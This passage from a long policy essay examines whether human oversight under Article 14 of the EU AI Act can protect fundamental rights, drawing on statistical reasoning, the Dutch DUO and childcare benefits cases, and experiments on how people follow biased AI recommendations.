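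The pacing problem is that technology changes faster than law. Product law usually copes because the ways a pump can injure someone are fairly stable and engineers can update the standards. The AI Act, however, has to specify risks in advance for a technology whose uses keep changing. As Lewis and colleagues recount, large language models advanced so quickly during the negotiations that the legislature had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the product framework could not easily cover because it regulates systems by their specific uses. Annex III has a similar weakness because it lists uses in advance. Article 14 will not apply to a new use that harms people's rights until somebody adds it to the list, unless the system falls under product law.

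A regulatory lens is the way a law frames its subject, which affects the problems its enforcers notice. Product law treats an AI system as an object with a maker, an intended purpose and perhaps some defects. This framing suits the pump. In the benefit office, however, the injustice may lie in the agency's decision to withhold payment during every investigation, or to investigate only flagged applicants. Neither decision is a property of the software, and even a perfect technical file would not reveal it.

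Organisations tend to keep working in the ways they already know, which is called institutional path dependence. Market surveillance authorities and standards bodies have long experience of physical hazards such as electric shocks and crushed fingers, so they are likely to reduce questions about discrimination to tests, thresholds and documents. The draft standard on oversight, which has no heading on discrimination, may already be an example of this tendency.

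The argument began as a working paper on the draft Act, *The EU AI act*. In it, Almada and Petit (2023) called the combination of product safety and rights protection a "medley" and wrote of "a mismatch between means and ends" where the later article refers to the regulatory lens. In the benefit office, the means would be technical documentation and the end would be equal treatment. Almada and Petit also warned that the medley might deliver too little of both. They proposed changes to the text, whereas the 2025 article looks to the Act's implementation and to future laws.

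Their claim is that the hybrid can fail if the people who apply it ignore the differences, so it does not imply that a product law can never protect rights. The point about path dependence is partly a prediction about enforcement, which nobody can properly test for Article 14 before the first duties start to apply in December 2027.

### The internal market as a legal basis

The EU chose product law despite its awkward fit with rights partly because it can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and the Charter does not add any. No treaty article provides for a general law on fundamental rights. Article 19 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) allows laws against discrimination, but only if every government in the Council agrees. Article 114 TFEU lets the Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council harmonise national laws to improve the internal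 market.

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) rests on Article 114 and on Article 16, which concerns data protection. For the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council relied on Article 114 alone. The Act's legal basis also shows in its statement of purpose. Article 1, as quoted in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, begins with the functioning of the internal market, then turns to the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights.

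Marusvić, in *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, considers how secure this basis is. In *Tobacco Advertising* (2000), the Court of Justice held that the EU may not use Article 114 for a law that really has another purpose and only incidentally helps the market. But the EU can act before national laws diverge if obstacles to trade are likely and the measure is designed to prevent them. In *Inuit II* (2015), a case about seal products, the Court added that the preamble need only describe the general situation that led to the law. The AI Act's preamble does this, stating that some Member States had already explored national rules and that differing rules could fragment the market.

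Marusvić considers the legal basis strong insofar as the Act prevents such fragmentation. If protecting rights were the real aim, the basis would be weak, and critics could accuse the EU of "competence creep", the gradual extension of its powers into areas that the treaties leave to the Member States.

A challenge on this ground seems unlikely to succeed. In the tobacco case, the Court also accepted that once a law meets the conditions of Article 114, public health can be a decisive reason for its content, and the same should be true of rights.

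Marusvić is also concerned that a market law may favour safety slightly over rights and treat rights as a matter of technique and procedure, for example through conformity assessment. But Article 114 of the treaty does not oblige the EU to use CE marking. The Digital Services Act is also based on Article 114, and it regulates online platforms partly through complaint procedures, independent audits and access to data for researchers. The EU could probably have given affected persons a role in Article 14 of the AI Act under the same treaty article.

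### Can standards bodies specify the protection of rights?

Because the EU chose the product model, much of the detail now depends on technical committees. Lewis and colleagues see some advantages in this, because industry experts know the current technology, can draw on international standards and are likely to write requirements that companies can follow.

They also describe several reasons for doubt. The work is slow and technical, so large multinational companies supply most of the participants, while charities, universities and small firms struggle to keep up. The European committee can adopt international standards, over which European civil society has even less influence. Standards bodies also charge for their documents, so people might have to pay to read rules that affect their rights. In Case C-588/21 P, the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in free access to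 harmonised standards. When standards bodies deal with ethical questions, they mostly publish only technical reports that set no requirements.

In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argue that deciding whether a risk is acceptable involves values and depends on context, so it needs detailed guidance or involvement from regulators, and meaningful input from the people affected. They preferred the Parliament's draft of the Act, which openly called for reasonableness and a comparison of costs and benefits, to the Commission's formula of reducing risk "as far as possible".

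Technical committees can still settle how to count wrongful flags, how many cases a comparison between groups needs, and what records a provider should keep. Without agreed methods, the agency and the applicants would argue about the figures before they got to the law. But no committee can decide in advance whether a wrongful-flag rate of 6% for one group and 3% for another is justified, because that depends on the agency's legal powers, its alternatives, and how much fraud the tool prevents.

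Following the standards creates a presumption of conformity only with the AI Act's requirements, so the agency gains no presumption that it is respecting the Charter or equality law. But a busy agency may take the CE marking as a sign that lawyers have already checked the tool for discrimination.

### Replies to the critics

The AI Act can be defended against much of this criticism only because it does not have to protect rights on its own. According to its preamble, existing EU law on data protection, employment and non-discrimination continues to apply, and a system's high-risk classification does not make its use lawful. Ruschemeier and Bareis, in *Searching for Harmonised Rules*, also point out that AI was never unregulated, although they trace most of the Act's shortcomings to its attempt to combine rights protection with risk assessment for products. On this defence, the Act adds minimum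 technical duties, and the agency still has to meet all five conditions of Article 52(1).

This answers the objection that the Act turns rights into something a provider can trade away. The provider may accept a residual risk of discrimination under Article 9, but that does not make the discrimination lawful. However, to keep the market open, the Act also stops Member States from imposing further restrictions on AI unless the Act expressly allows them, as it does for laws that give workers more protection. So a national parliament that thought Article 14 too weak could not simply pass a stricter version for every high-risk system.

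The other laws also depend heavily on somebody bringing a case. An applicant has to know about the tool, suspect that it treats people like her unequally and find evidence in other people's files. Product law has an advantage here because its duties apply before anyone has complained or suffered harm. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) defends the Act as an answer to the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators know too little about a new technology while it is easy to change and learn enough only once it is hard to change. The paper draws analogies with aviation, pharmaceuticals and welfare systems. Aviation is more like the pump than the benefit office, because nobody disputes that a plane has crashed.

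Gauci, in *The European Union's AI Settlement*, is less impressed by the Act's early duties. Environmental law requires an assessment before an authority consents to a project, and lets the public take part. Data protection law requires an organisation to consult the supervisory authority if its plans still carry a high risk after precautions. Gauci finds the AI Act closer to anti-money-laundering law, under which banks assess and document their own risks. Gauci also sees no authority that can stop a system on rights grounds alone.

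This comparison is fair for the period before sale, when most providers of Annex III systems assess themselves, but it understates what can happen afterwards. Article 82 covers systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk to fundamental rights. When a market surveillance authority finds such a system, it must require the operator to address the risk. However, the authority has to discover the problem first, and Article 82 gives the applicant no way to make the authority act.

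A third reply is that critics misunderstand what kind of law the Act is. Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, argue that rights in EU technology law are tools of "administrative ordering", which help the EU manage risk and coordinate power across many jurisdictions. They trace this approach to a European concern with the balance of power that dates back to the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. Gauci takes up their argument and advises companies to invest in evidence that a market surveillance authority will accept. Lewis and colleagues offer a more hopeful version. They accept that methods for managing risks to rights are much less mature than those for safety, but treat the Act as a framework in which authorities, companies and affected groups can learn what works.

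This reading is persuasive as a description of the Act's institutions. Authorities in 27 countries need common procedures, and they can share a technical file more easily than a theory of equality. The history is less convincing, because a tradition reaching back to 1648 could explain almost any EU law. The reading also does not settle what Article 14 means. Paragraph 2 lists fundamental rights among the interests that oversight must aim to protect, and courts will have to give those words some effect, whatever the legislature's motives were.

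None of these replies explains how Article 14 is supposed to achieve that aim in the benefit office. Article 9 requires the provider to judge whether a risk is acceptable, but not to show that the agency can justify interfering with a right. The caseworker has to deal with whatever risk remains. She can correct a flag caused by counting someone's income twice. But she cannot tell from the file whether the law allowed the agency to use data on foreign transfers, whether a milder tool would have worked as well, or how often the tool flags people born abroad.

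## What one overseer can and cannot see

How well Article 14 protects a right depends first on what information reaches the overseer. Some violations are visible in a single file, but the evidence of others is spread over thousands of files or is in no file at all. In those cases, even a skilled and conscientious overseer has nothing to act on.

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, argue that the legislature wanted overseers to counter discrimination. The overseer must be able to detect anomalies, which can include unfair outputs, and non-discrimination is one of the rights that oversight must aim to protect. They concede that this "may be a high expectation". They also distinguish individual fairness, where people with the same attributes receive similar predictions, from group fairness, where groups such as women and men receive proportionally similar outcomes.

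The caseworker can roughly check individual fairness, but not group fairness, by comparing two files. If two applicants have the same income, rent and family size, and the tool has flagged only one of them, she has reason to ask why.

### Indirect discrimination and the comparison of groups

Discrimination is direct when a rule treats people worse because of a protected characteristic, for example by adding risk points for women. An overseer who can read the rule can see the discrimination. Indirect discrimination comes from a rule that mentions no such characteristic but disadvantages people who share one. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Spanish pension rule that disadvantaged part-time workers. The Court of Justice found the rule indirectly discriminatory in 2012 because more than 80% of part-time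 workers in Spain were women.

The claimant, Isabel Elbal Moreno, had worked as a cleaner four hours a week for 18 years. Under the rule, she would have needed 100 years of such work to qualify for a pension. An official reading her file could have seen that the rule was harsh on her, but would have needed figures on the whole workforce to see that it was harsh on women.

EU equality law also lets claimants prove a disadvantage without statistics. For example, a ban on head coverings obviously burdens some religious groups more than others. But a risk score combines several inputs, and their effect on a group is rarely clear from the inputs alone, so claimants usually have to compare how the tool treats different groups.

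A disparity alone does not prove indirect discrimination. It may be due to chance or to a bad comparison, or the agency may be able to justify it. For example, if one group includes more self-employed people, whose changing incomes lead to more mistakes on the form, some of the extra flags would point to real errors. A court would then have to ask whether the agency could have found those errors in a way that hurt the group less. Still, a marked disparity can shift the burden of proof, so that the agency has to justify its tool.

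### A caseworker with 200 applications a year

This example uses new invented figures for the scoring tool to estimate how many files a caseworker would need before she could notice a disparity. The tool flags 10% of applicants in group A and 14% in group B, counting both correct and incorrect flags. One applicant in five belongs to group B. The caseworker handles 200 applications a year, sees both flagged and unflagged ones, knows every applicant's group and keeps perfect records.

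In an average year she sees 160 applicants from group A, of whom the tool flags 16, and 40 from group B, of whom it flags five or six. If the tool flagged both groups at the same rate, she would expect about four flags in group B, so her only evidence of unequal treatment is one or two extra flags.

Statisticians compare such a difference with its standard error, which is roughly the amount by which chance alone tends to shift it:

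Standard error = √(0.10 × 0.90 / 160 + 0.14 × 0.86 / 40) ≈ 0.06

The real difference is 0.04, or about 0.7 standard errors. By convention, a difference counts as statistically significant at about two standard errors (1.96), because chance alone produces one that large only 5% of the time. The caseworker has about a one in ten chance of seeing a significant difference in a given year. In roughly one year in four, the tool would appear from her files to flag group B less often than group A.

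To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which statisticians call 80% power, she needs enough applications for it to amount to 2.8 standard errors:

Applications needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 / 0.8 + 0.14 × 0.86 / 0.2) / 0.04² ≈ 3,500

At 200 a year, this would take her some 17 years, and the agency would surely have replaced the tool by then. If group B made up only 5% of applicants, she would need about 12,300 applications, or 61 years. Large disparities are much easier to find. If the tool flagged 30% of group B, she would need about 230 applications, or 14 months.

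### A caseworker who sees only flagged files

In most agencies the caseworker would not see every application, because the purpose of the tool is to select the files that need attention. Suppose that she handles 200 flagged files a year instead. The tool flags 10.8% of all applicants, so her files come from about 1,850 applications. Group B's share of them is:

0.2 × 0.14 / (0.2 × 0.14 + 0.8 × 0.10) ≈ 26%

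About 52 of her 200 files therefore come from group B. She can't tell from this number alone whether the tool flags one group more often than the other, because that depends on group B's share of applicants. If group B made up 26% of applicants, the tool would be flagging both groups at the same rate, and if it made up 40%, the tool would be flagging group B less often.

Now suppose somebody tells her that group B makes up 20% of applicants. An even-handed tool would send her about 40 files from group B, with a standard error of √(200 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 5.7. Her 52 files are about 2.1 standard errors above that, just past the usual threshold for statistical significance. With the same underlying disparity, her count would pass that threshold in only a little more than half of all years. For an 80% chance of detecting the disparity, she would need about 380 flagged files, less than two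 years' work.

This is far better than 17 years, but it rests on much the same evidence, because 380 flagged files come from about 3,500 applications. Knowing group B's share of applicants saves her from reading the other 3,100. The missing denominator therefore matters as much as the number of files, and it has to describe the same pool of applicants that her files come from. If she used group B's share of the town's population instead, or if her files came from a district where more applicants belonged to group B, she could find a disparity where there was none or miss a real one.

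*Human oversight of AI systems*, a Polish legal commentary from In Principle, describes an overseer who works only with such totals. In its example, an AI system decides on employees' pay rises, and the overseer checks that the results stay within a defined level of parity, without examining individual decisions. This person could quickly find the disparity in the benefit office but would not notice that the tool had counted one applicant's income twice.

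### Missing traits, missing cases and divided work

Even with the right denominator, the caseworker has to know which group each applicant belongs to. Benefit files rarely record ethnic origin or religion, and data protection law restricts collecting such data, although the AI Act allows an exception for bias testing under strict conditions. She could guess from surnames, but she would misclassify many people, and some protected characteristics can't be inferred from a name.

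She also never sees the people whom the tool should have flagged and did not. Among the fairness measures that Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, define, demographic parity requires an equal rate of flags in each group. The caseworker has been testing for this. Equalised opportunity requires an equal true positive rate, which here is the share of incorrect applications that the tool catches:

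True positive rate = TP / (TP + FN)

TP is the number of incorrect applications the tool flags, and FN is the number it misses. If the tool catches most of group B's mistakes and few of group A's, group B pays back more money for the same conduct. The agency can find the missed cases only by checking some unflagged files too, preferably at random.

Dividing the work among many people makes the pattern even harder to see. Suppose the agency receives 10,000 applications a year and 50 caseworkers handle 200 each. The difference between the groups is 0.7 standard errors for each caseworker but 4.7 for the agency as a whole. Within a year the agency has strong evidence of the disparity, but nobody sees it unless someone combines the caseworkers' figures.

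A caseworker also cannot make up for this by looking harder for patterns. If she tests 20 traits at the 5% significance level, she should expect about one false alarm even if the tool is unbiased.

### Which harms a single file reveals

Unequal flag rates in the benefit office are only one example of harm to fundamental rights. The table sorts some common harms by the evidence that reveals them. An override prevents a harm only if it comes before the decision takes effect. After that, it can at most repair the damage to one person.

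| Harm | Evidence that reveals it | Can one overseer detect it? | Effect of an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken identity or wrong data | A document or person that contradicts the record | Often, if she has a second source | Can prevent the harm to this person |
| Hardship that the model ignores | The person's own circumstances | Yes, if the person can explain them | Can prevent the harm to this person, if the rules leave discretion |
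| Unlawful criterion visible in the file | The list of inputs or reasons | Yes, if she knows the law | Corrects one case only |
| Proxy discrimination | Comparisons between groups | She may suspect it but can rarely establish it | Corrects one case only |
| Unequal error rates | Verified outcomes by group, including unflagged cases | Only a large gap in wrongful flags | Corrects one case only |
| Drift | Flags and verified errors over time | Only a sudden change | Corrects one case only |
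| Chilling effects of surveillance | Surveys, or data on people who stay away | No | None |

Mistaken identity comes closest to the nurse's situation with the pump. A police officer who compares a face recognition match with the person in front of him has a definite question and independent evidence to answer it, so the second person's check that Article 14(5) requires for remote biometric identification makes sense for this harm. But if a benefit file contains a wrong income and nothing that contradicts it, the caseworker has no reason to doubt it. And if the mistake comes from a shared database, it may return next month even after she corrects it.

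A person has the clearest advantage over both the model and the statistician in recognising hardship. Corrêa and colleagues describe a teacher who talks to a student with poor marks and learns that the student has, for instance, a learning disability or has to care for siblings at home. A model that predicts results from past marks would not include this, and an average over thousands of students would hide it. The teacher can extend a deadline at once, but only for students who come to her attention and are willing to tell her about their difficulties.

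An unlawful criterion needs different treatment, because a single file can reveal a violation that affects everyone the tool scores. If the tool lists "nationality" among the reasons for a score, the caseworker needs no further evidence. Clearing that applicant leaves the criterion in place for thousands of others, so she should report it to someone who can remove it.

In proxy discrimination, the tool relies on a neutral input, such as money transfers from abroad, that correlates with a protected characteristic. A well-informed caseworker may suspect that this input affects migrants more, but she would need comparisons between groups to confirm it.

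Error rates can differ between groups even when flag rates are equal. Suppose the tool flags 10% of each group, but half of the flags are wrong in group A and three-quarters are wrong in group B. A caseworker who learned the outcome of 200 flagged cases would see a difference of about 3.2 standard errors, which is large enough for her to detect. But many caseworkers pass a file on and never learn how the investigation ended. Even if she did learn the outcomes of flagged cases, she could not see whether the tool missed more cases in one group than in the other.

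Drift is a change in how well a tool performs because the world or the data have changed since its developers built it. For example, a rise in rents might make ordinary claims look suspicious to the tool. If its flag rate rose from 10% to 30%, anyone in the office would notice. If it rose from 10% to 15% from one year to the next, a caseworker who handles 200 applications a year would see a change of only about 1.5 standard errors, which is too small to rule out chance.

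Chilling effects leave no record for an overseer to review. A lone parent who hears about the investigations may decide not to claim a benefit she is entitled to, and someone who fears facial recognition cameras may stay away from a demonstration. Even an overseer who corrected every false match would not help the people who stayed at home. The Court of Justice took this kind of harm seriously in *Digital Rights Ireland*, where it noted that storing communications data could make people feel they were under constant surveillance.

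### The student-grant checks at DUO

Two Dutch cases show how far this sorting works in practice. The first concerns the Education Executive Agency (DUO), which pays students a higher grant if they live away from their parents. Between 2012 and June 2023, it used a risk profile to help decide whose living situation to check. The profile gave each student 0 to 180 points based on age, type of education and distance from the parents' address, according to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024). DUO's employees then reviewed the list and chose students for a home visit, using further criteria such as the number of people registered at the address. An outside firm made the visits, and DUO decided whether to reclaim money and impose a fine.

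The profile was a simple set of rules written by people, so it might not count as an AI system under the AI Act. The overseer of a more complex tool would lack the same information.

DUO's employees had ample access to individual cases. *Onderzoek Misbruik Uitwonendenbeurs*, by the consultancy PwC (2024), found that a small number of them carried out all the critical steps, from desk research to decisions on fines. But they had no overall picture of whom the process selected. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023), DUO did not record students' ethnicity or origin, which the minister said made it hard to check for discrimination.

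In May 2024, the national statistics office, Statistics Netherlands, provided the decisive figures, which were group totals on where students and their parents were born. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used them to follow the students who held the grant in February 2014 through the process. It counts a student as having a non-European background if the student or a parent was born outside Europe.

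| Stage, 2014 | Students | Share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| Held the grant | 248,650 | 22% |
| Had a high-risk score | 42,800 | 36% |
| Selected by employees for a check | 2,810 | 63% |
| Misused the grant, according to DUO | 1,240 | 86% |

The profile contained no data on origin, but two of its inputs, type of education and distance from the parents' home, were proxies for it. In 2014, 63% of grant holders on the lowest vocational courses had a non-European background, compared with 13% at universities. The share was 42% among students who lived within a kilometre of their parents but at a different postcode, and 11% among those who lived at least 50 kilometres away. Age partly offset the effect.

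The employees' own selection then widened the gap. Among students with high-risk scores, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be chosen as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced and pointed to possible causes in the work instructions, such as the rule that excluded student houses from visits. People reviewing one file at a time can therefore add to a disparity by following instructions, without noticing it.

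The pattern was less uniform in 2019, when most grant holders were vocational students. That year, the profile gave high-risk scores slightly less often to students with a non-European background than to those of Dutch origin. Many students born outside Europe fell into an "unknown risk" category because DUO had no address for their parents. But employees still selected students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often as those of Dutch origin.

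These disparities are far larger than the one in the benefit office. Of 200 students selected for a check in 2014, about 126 would have had a non-European background, compared with 44 (22%) if selection had been unrelated to background. The gap is 14 standard errors, and 20 files would have been enough to reveal it. DUO's employees saw plenty of files, but they had no record of students' backgrounds and did not have the 22% figure for comparison.

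Outsiders noticed the problem when they saw the selected students as a group. In 2020 DUO accidentally emailed one student and 28 others with all the addresses visible, and the student saw that nearly all had surnames that did not sound Dutch. The student's lawyer raised the matter with DUO and then in court, but the court did not investigate the profile. In June 2023 journalists reported that they had asked 32 lawyers about their clients in such cases, and that 367 of the 376 students had a migration background. These students had all found a lawyer, so they were not a representative sample, but the minister stopped using the profile at once.

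There had also been internal warnings. Amnesty International reports that PwC counted four clear signals of possible bias between 2010 and 2023 that the authorities did not handle with enough care. In 2017 and again in 2021, officials checked whether the profile used race and concluded from its "objective criteria" that it did not discriminate. Such a check can find an unlawful criterion but not a proxy for race.

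Before the national statistics became available, PwC had to use the make-up of students' neighbourhoods as a substitute for their origin. In 2017, 40% of the students whom employees selected in the desk review lived in neighbourhoods where many residents had a migration background, compared with 31% of those they passed over. This difference suggested bias, but it made the problem look milder than the linked data later did. PwC also used random checks from 2014 and 2017 to study the cases that DUO never saw. The first step of the process would have missed 74% of the students in those samples who misused the grant.

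Holstege and colleagues tested a way to search for bias without data on students' origin. Their software groups students by other characteristics and looks for clusters with unusually many high-risk scores. In the 2014 data it found one such cluster, containing 16% of the students. Half of them had high-risk scores, compared with 3% and 19% in the other two clusters. An agency can use this to decide where to look. But the profile used only three inputs, so it is unsurprising that the software detected their effect, and the researchers still needed the national statistics to estimate that 41% of that cluster had a non-European background.

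The legal question also depended on whether the disparity could be justified. One argument for the profile is that DUO's checks in 2014 found misuse in 39% of cases, compared with about 4% in a random sample. Amnesty replies that the 39% probably includes students whom DUO wrongly accused, and that the figure does not account for the harm to everyone else who was checked. In Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), the education minister concluded that the indirect discrimination had no justification. DUO had never based the selection on validated research or evaluated it carefully, and the random samples showed that age and level of education did not predict misuse well enough. The minister decided to reverse the fines and repayments of an expected 10,000 students, at a cost of more than €47 million.

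The case also shows how little correcting individual decisions can reveal. According to the journalists' figures, more than 6,000 students objected to DUO's decisions, and about one in five succeeded. Algorithm Audit found that DUO upheld objections equally often whatever the student's origin, so this stage seems to have been even-handed. DUO thus corrected more than 1,000 decisions while the profile that had helped select those students stayed in use.

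### The childcare benefits affair

Much of the harm in the Dutch childcare benefits affair was of a kind that an overseer can see in a single file. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to choose which childcare benefit applications to check for fraud. Amnesty International reports that the model used "non-Dutch nationality" as a risk criterion and that a self-learning element led it to concentrate on lower-income households. The authority pursued parents harshly even over minor mistakes or missing paperwork. The affair harmed tens of thousands of people, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

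The tax authority's officials could see individual case files. But according to *Xenophobic Machines*, Amnesty's 2021 report on the affair, officials who reviewed a high-scoring application were not told why it had scored high. They therefore could not see an unlawful criterion that would have been obvious on a list of reasons.

The hardship was easier to see, and at least one insider saw it. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer in the authority's benefits department, wrote a memo concluding that the authority had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice. Detecting a problem therefore does not ensure that overseers will act on it or that anyone will listen to them.

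The harm came to light mostly through people outside the authority. Parents and their lawyers fought individual cases for years. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of 232 families. The authority had stopped their payments because it suspected their childminding agency, so not all of the harm came from the model. Journalists and members of parliament then uncovered much of the rest. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority established that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Its investigators needed only access to the model's inputs to find that criterion, not statistics on thousands of families.

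## Experiments on whether overseers correct unfair outputs

An overseer who knows that a tool may discriminate can still follow its advice or override it in ways that reflect her own prejudices. Researchers have studied both problems by giving people recommendations with a known bias and recording their choices.

### Hiring and lending decisions in Italy and Germany

The most relevant experiment for Article 14 comes from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's scientific service. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) warned professionals that their tool could discriminate, a warning the caseworker in the benefit office lacks.

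The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for work. They also received a small loan, which tripled in value, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers used these results to train two kinds of AI model to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used each applicant's gender, nationality, age, education, income and interview score, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

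In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third had no AI, a third had a fair model and a third had a generic one. Those with AI saw an overall grade and a grade for each characteristic. The researchers told users of the generic model that it used gender and nationality, and that relying on it might therefore lead them to discriminate. All participants earned more if the applicants they chose did well at sums or repaid more of their loan.

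The warning did not change how often people followed the advice. They followed the generic models as often as the fair ones, but not very often. Even when one applicant's overall grade was clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. This weak influence still changed who got the jobs and loans. Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. With a fair model this preference disappeared, and with a generic model it turned into discrimination against women. The generic models also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair ones did not remove bias by nationality.

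Before the task, German professionals tended to say they preferred German applicants, and Italian professionals tended to say they preferred Italians. These preferences affected their choices about equally whether they used a fair model, a generic model or no AI. Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that people followed the generic AI more when it shared their preferences, and overrode the fair AI to follow their own. The two findings are compatible, because someone who always favours German applicants will agree more often with a tool that does the same.

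In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

The experiment has clear limits. It involved no real hiring, and skill at adding up numbers is a poor guide to how well someone would do most jobs. The payments rewarded good predictions, not equal treatment, and most participants would have earned more by always following either kind of AI. The generic models were also more accurate on the researchers' data, at about 91% against 85%, so participants who resisted them could expect to earn less. This makes the experiment a hard test of fairness, although a recruiter whose manager judges her by the performance of new staff faces a similar conflict.

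EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the JRC's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. It recommends monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and showing decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases.

### Résumé screening with biased recommendations

In a US study, *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found that people followed biased advice much more closely. They analysed the choices of 528 participants recruited online. Each participant read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three candidates for an interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified. Their names and memberships of student or cultural groups suggested that two were White and that the other two were both Black, both Hispanic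 or both Asian. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified and was included to catch inattentive participants.

Each participant did this four times, first without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. The moderate bias copied the preferences of real language models in a simulation of résumé screening. In the severe version, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. These were the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager:

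| AI recommendations | Share of recommendations that favoured White candidates | Probability that a participant chose more White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

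Participants had to choose three people, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to take two from one group and one from the other. The 90% figure is the probability that the two were White, not the share of chosen candidates who were White. The effect is still large, since this probability was about half without AI.

Participants may have found the bias hard to notice. The qualified candidates were about equally good, so no single recommendation was a mistake. Each participant saw the severe bias only once, and an unbiased tool that chose two of the four at random would pick both White candidates one time in six. Like the caseworker with 200 applications, participants had too few cases to tell a pattern from chance.

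Participants may have found some biases easier to spot than others. Among those who said the recommendations were unimportant to them, severe bias that matched common American stereotypes changed their choices by only about 4 percentage points on average, while the same amount of bias against the stereotypes changed them by about 49 points. This comparison was exploratory, but if it holds up, an overseer who has learned to look for familiar prejudices could easily miss an unfamiliar one in a new tool.

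Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. They tended to make stereotypical choices less often afterwards, by about 13 percentage points in some comparisons. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so more research is needed before giving the test to every overseer.

Most participants had little or no experience of hiring, and all the candidates were men. Participants also did not know that the researchers were studying bias, whereas users of the JRC's generic models had received a warning. Differences in experience, time pressure or how similar the candidates were could explain why the Americans followed the AI much more closely than the European professionals did. Still, the tool's bias affected the final choices in both experiments.

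Wilson and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, in which 260 people chose between German and Turkish candidates and relied less on the AI when they noticed its bias. The JRC's general warning did not reduce reliance in this way. Recognising bias in a particular recommendation may therefore reduce reliance more than knowing that a tool could be biased.

### Risk scores and selective adherence

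These experiments build on earlier work about courts and public officials. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Ben Green and Yiling Chen gave participants case files on people awaiting trial, with or without an algorithmic risk score. Participants who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone. The score also raised their estimates of risk for Black defendants and lowered them for white defendants, which Green and Chen called a "disparate interaction". A score can therefore affect groups differently because of how people use it, as well as how developers built it.

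A half-hour experiment cannot show whether judges change how they use a risk score over time. The same source reports Megan Stevenson's 2018 finding that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old habits.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. In the second of their three Dutch experiments, participants showed this tendency whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. In the third, conducted with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, they found no selective adherence. They suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. They found no automation bias in any of the three experiments.

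The alertness that follows a national scandal may fade, but the result suggests that selective adherence depends on circumstances rather than being a fixed feature of how officials think. Gaudeul and colleagues cite several other studies in which people relied on AI selectively, depending on whether it supported what they already believed.

### Reviewers who made outcomes fairer

Some of the best evidence in favour of human review comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its workers decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect need an investigation, and a tool gives them a risk score based on public records. For a time, a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's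 approval to override it.

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) then examined four years of decisions at the same hotline. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases the county investigated was 9 percentage points, but would have been 20 if the county had followed the tool alone. The workers said they looked at the family's whole situation and adjusted for what they knew the tool could not take into account. The effect on accuracy was less clear, and a smaller gap is not necessarily fairer, because the real risk to children may differ between the groups.

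The hotline workers had several advantages over the participants in the résumé experiment. They knew what the caller had said, which the score did not include, so they had independent evidence about each child. They used the tool every day and had learned some of its weaknesses. They were also experienced in judging risks to children, and the county expected them to use that judgement. A caseworker who sees only a score and the data behind it has much less basis for disagreeing with the score.

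Recruiters have also produced fairer results with AI than the AI produced alone. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied nearly 59,000 searches for candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, recruiters could either look at the AI's suggestions before searching the database of CVs themselves or skip them and only do their own search. Kaya and Bogers measured fairness with a ratio:

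Parity ratio = P(chosen | woman, qualified) / P(chosen | man, qualified)

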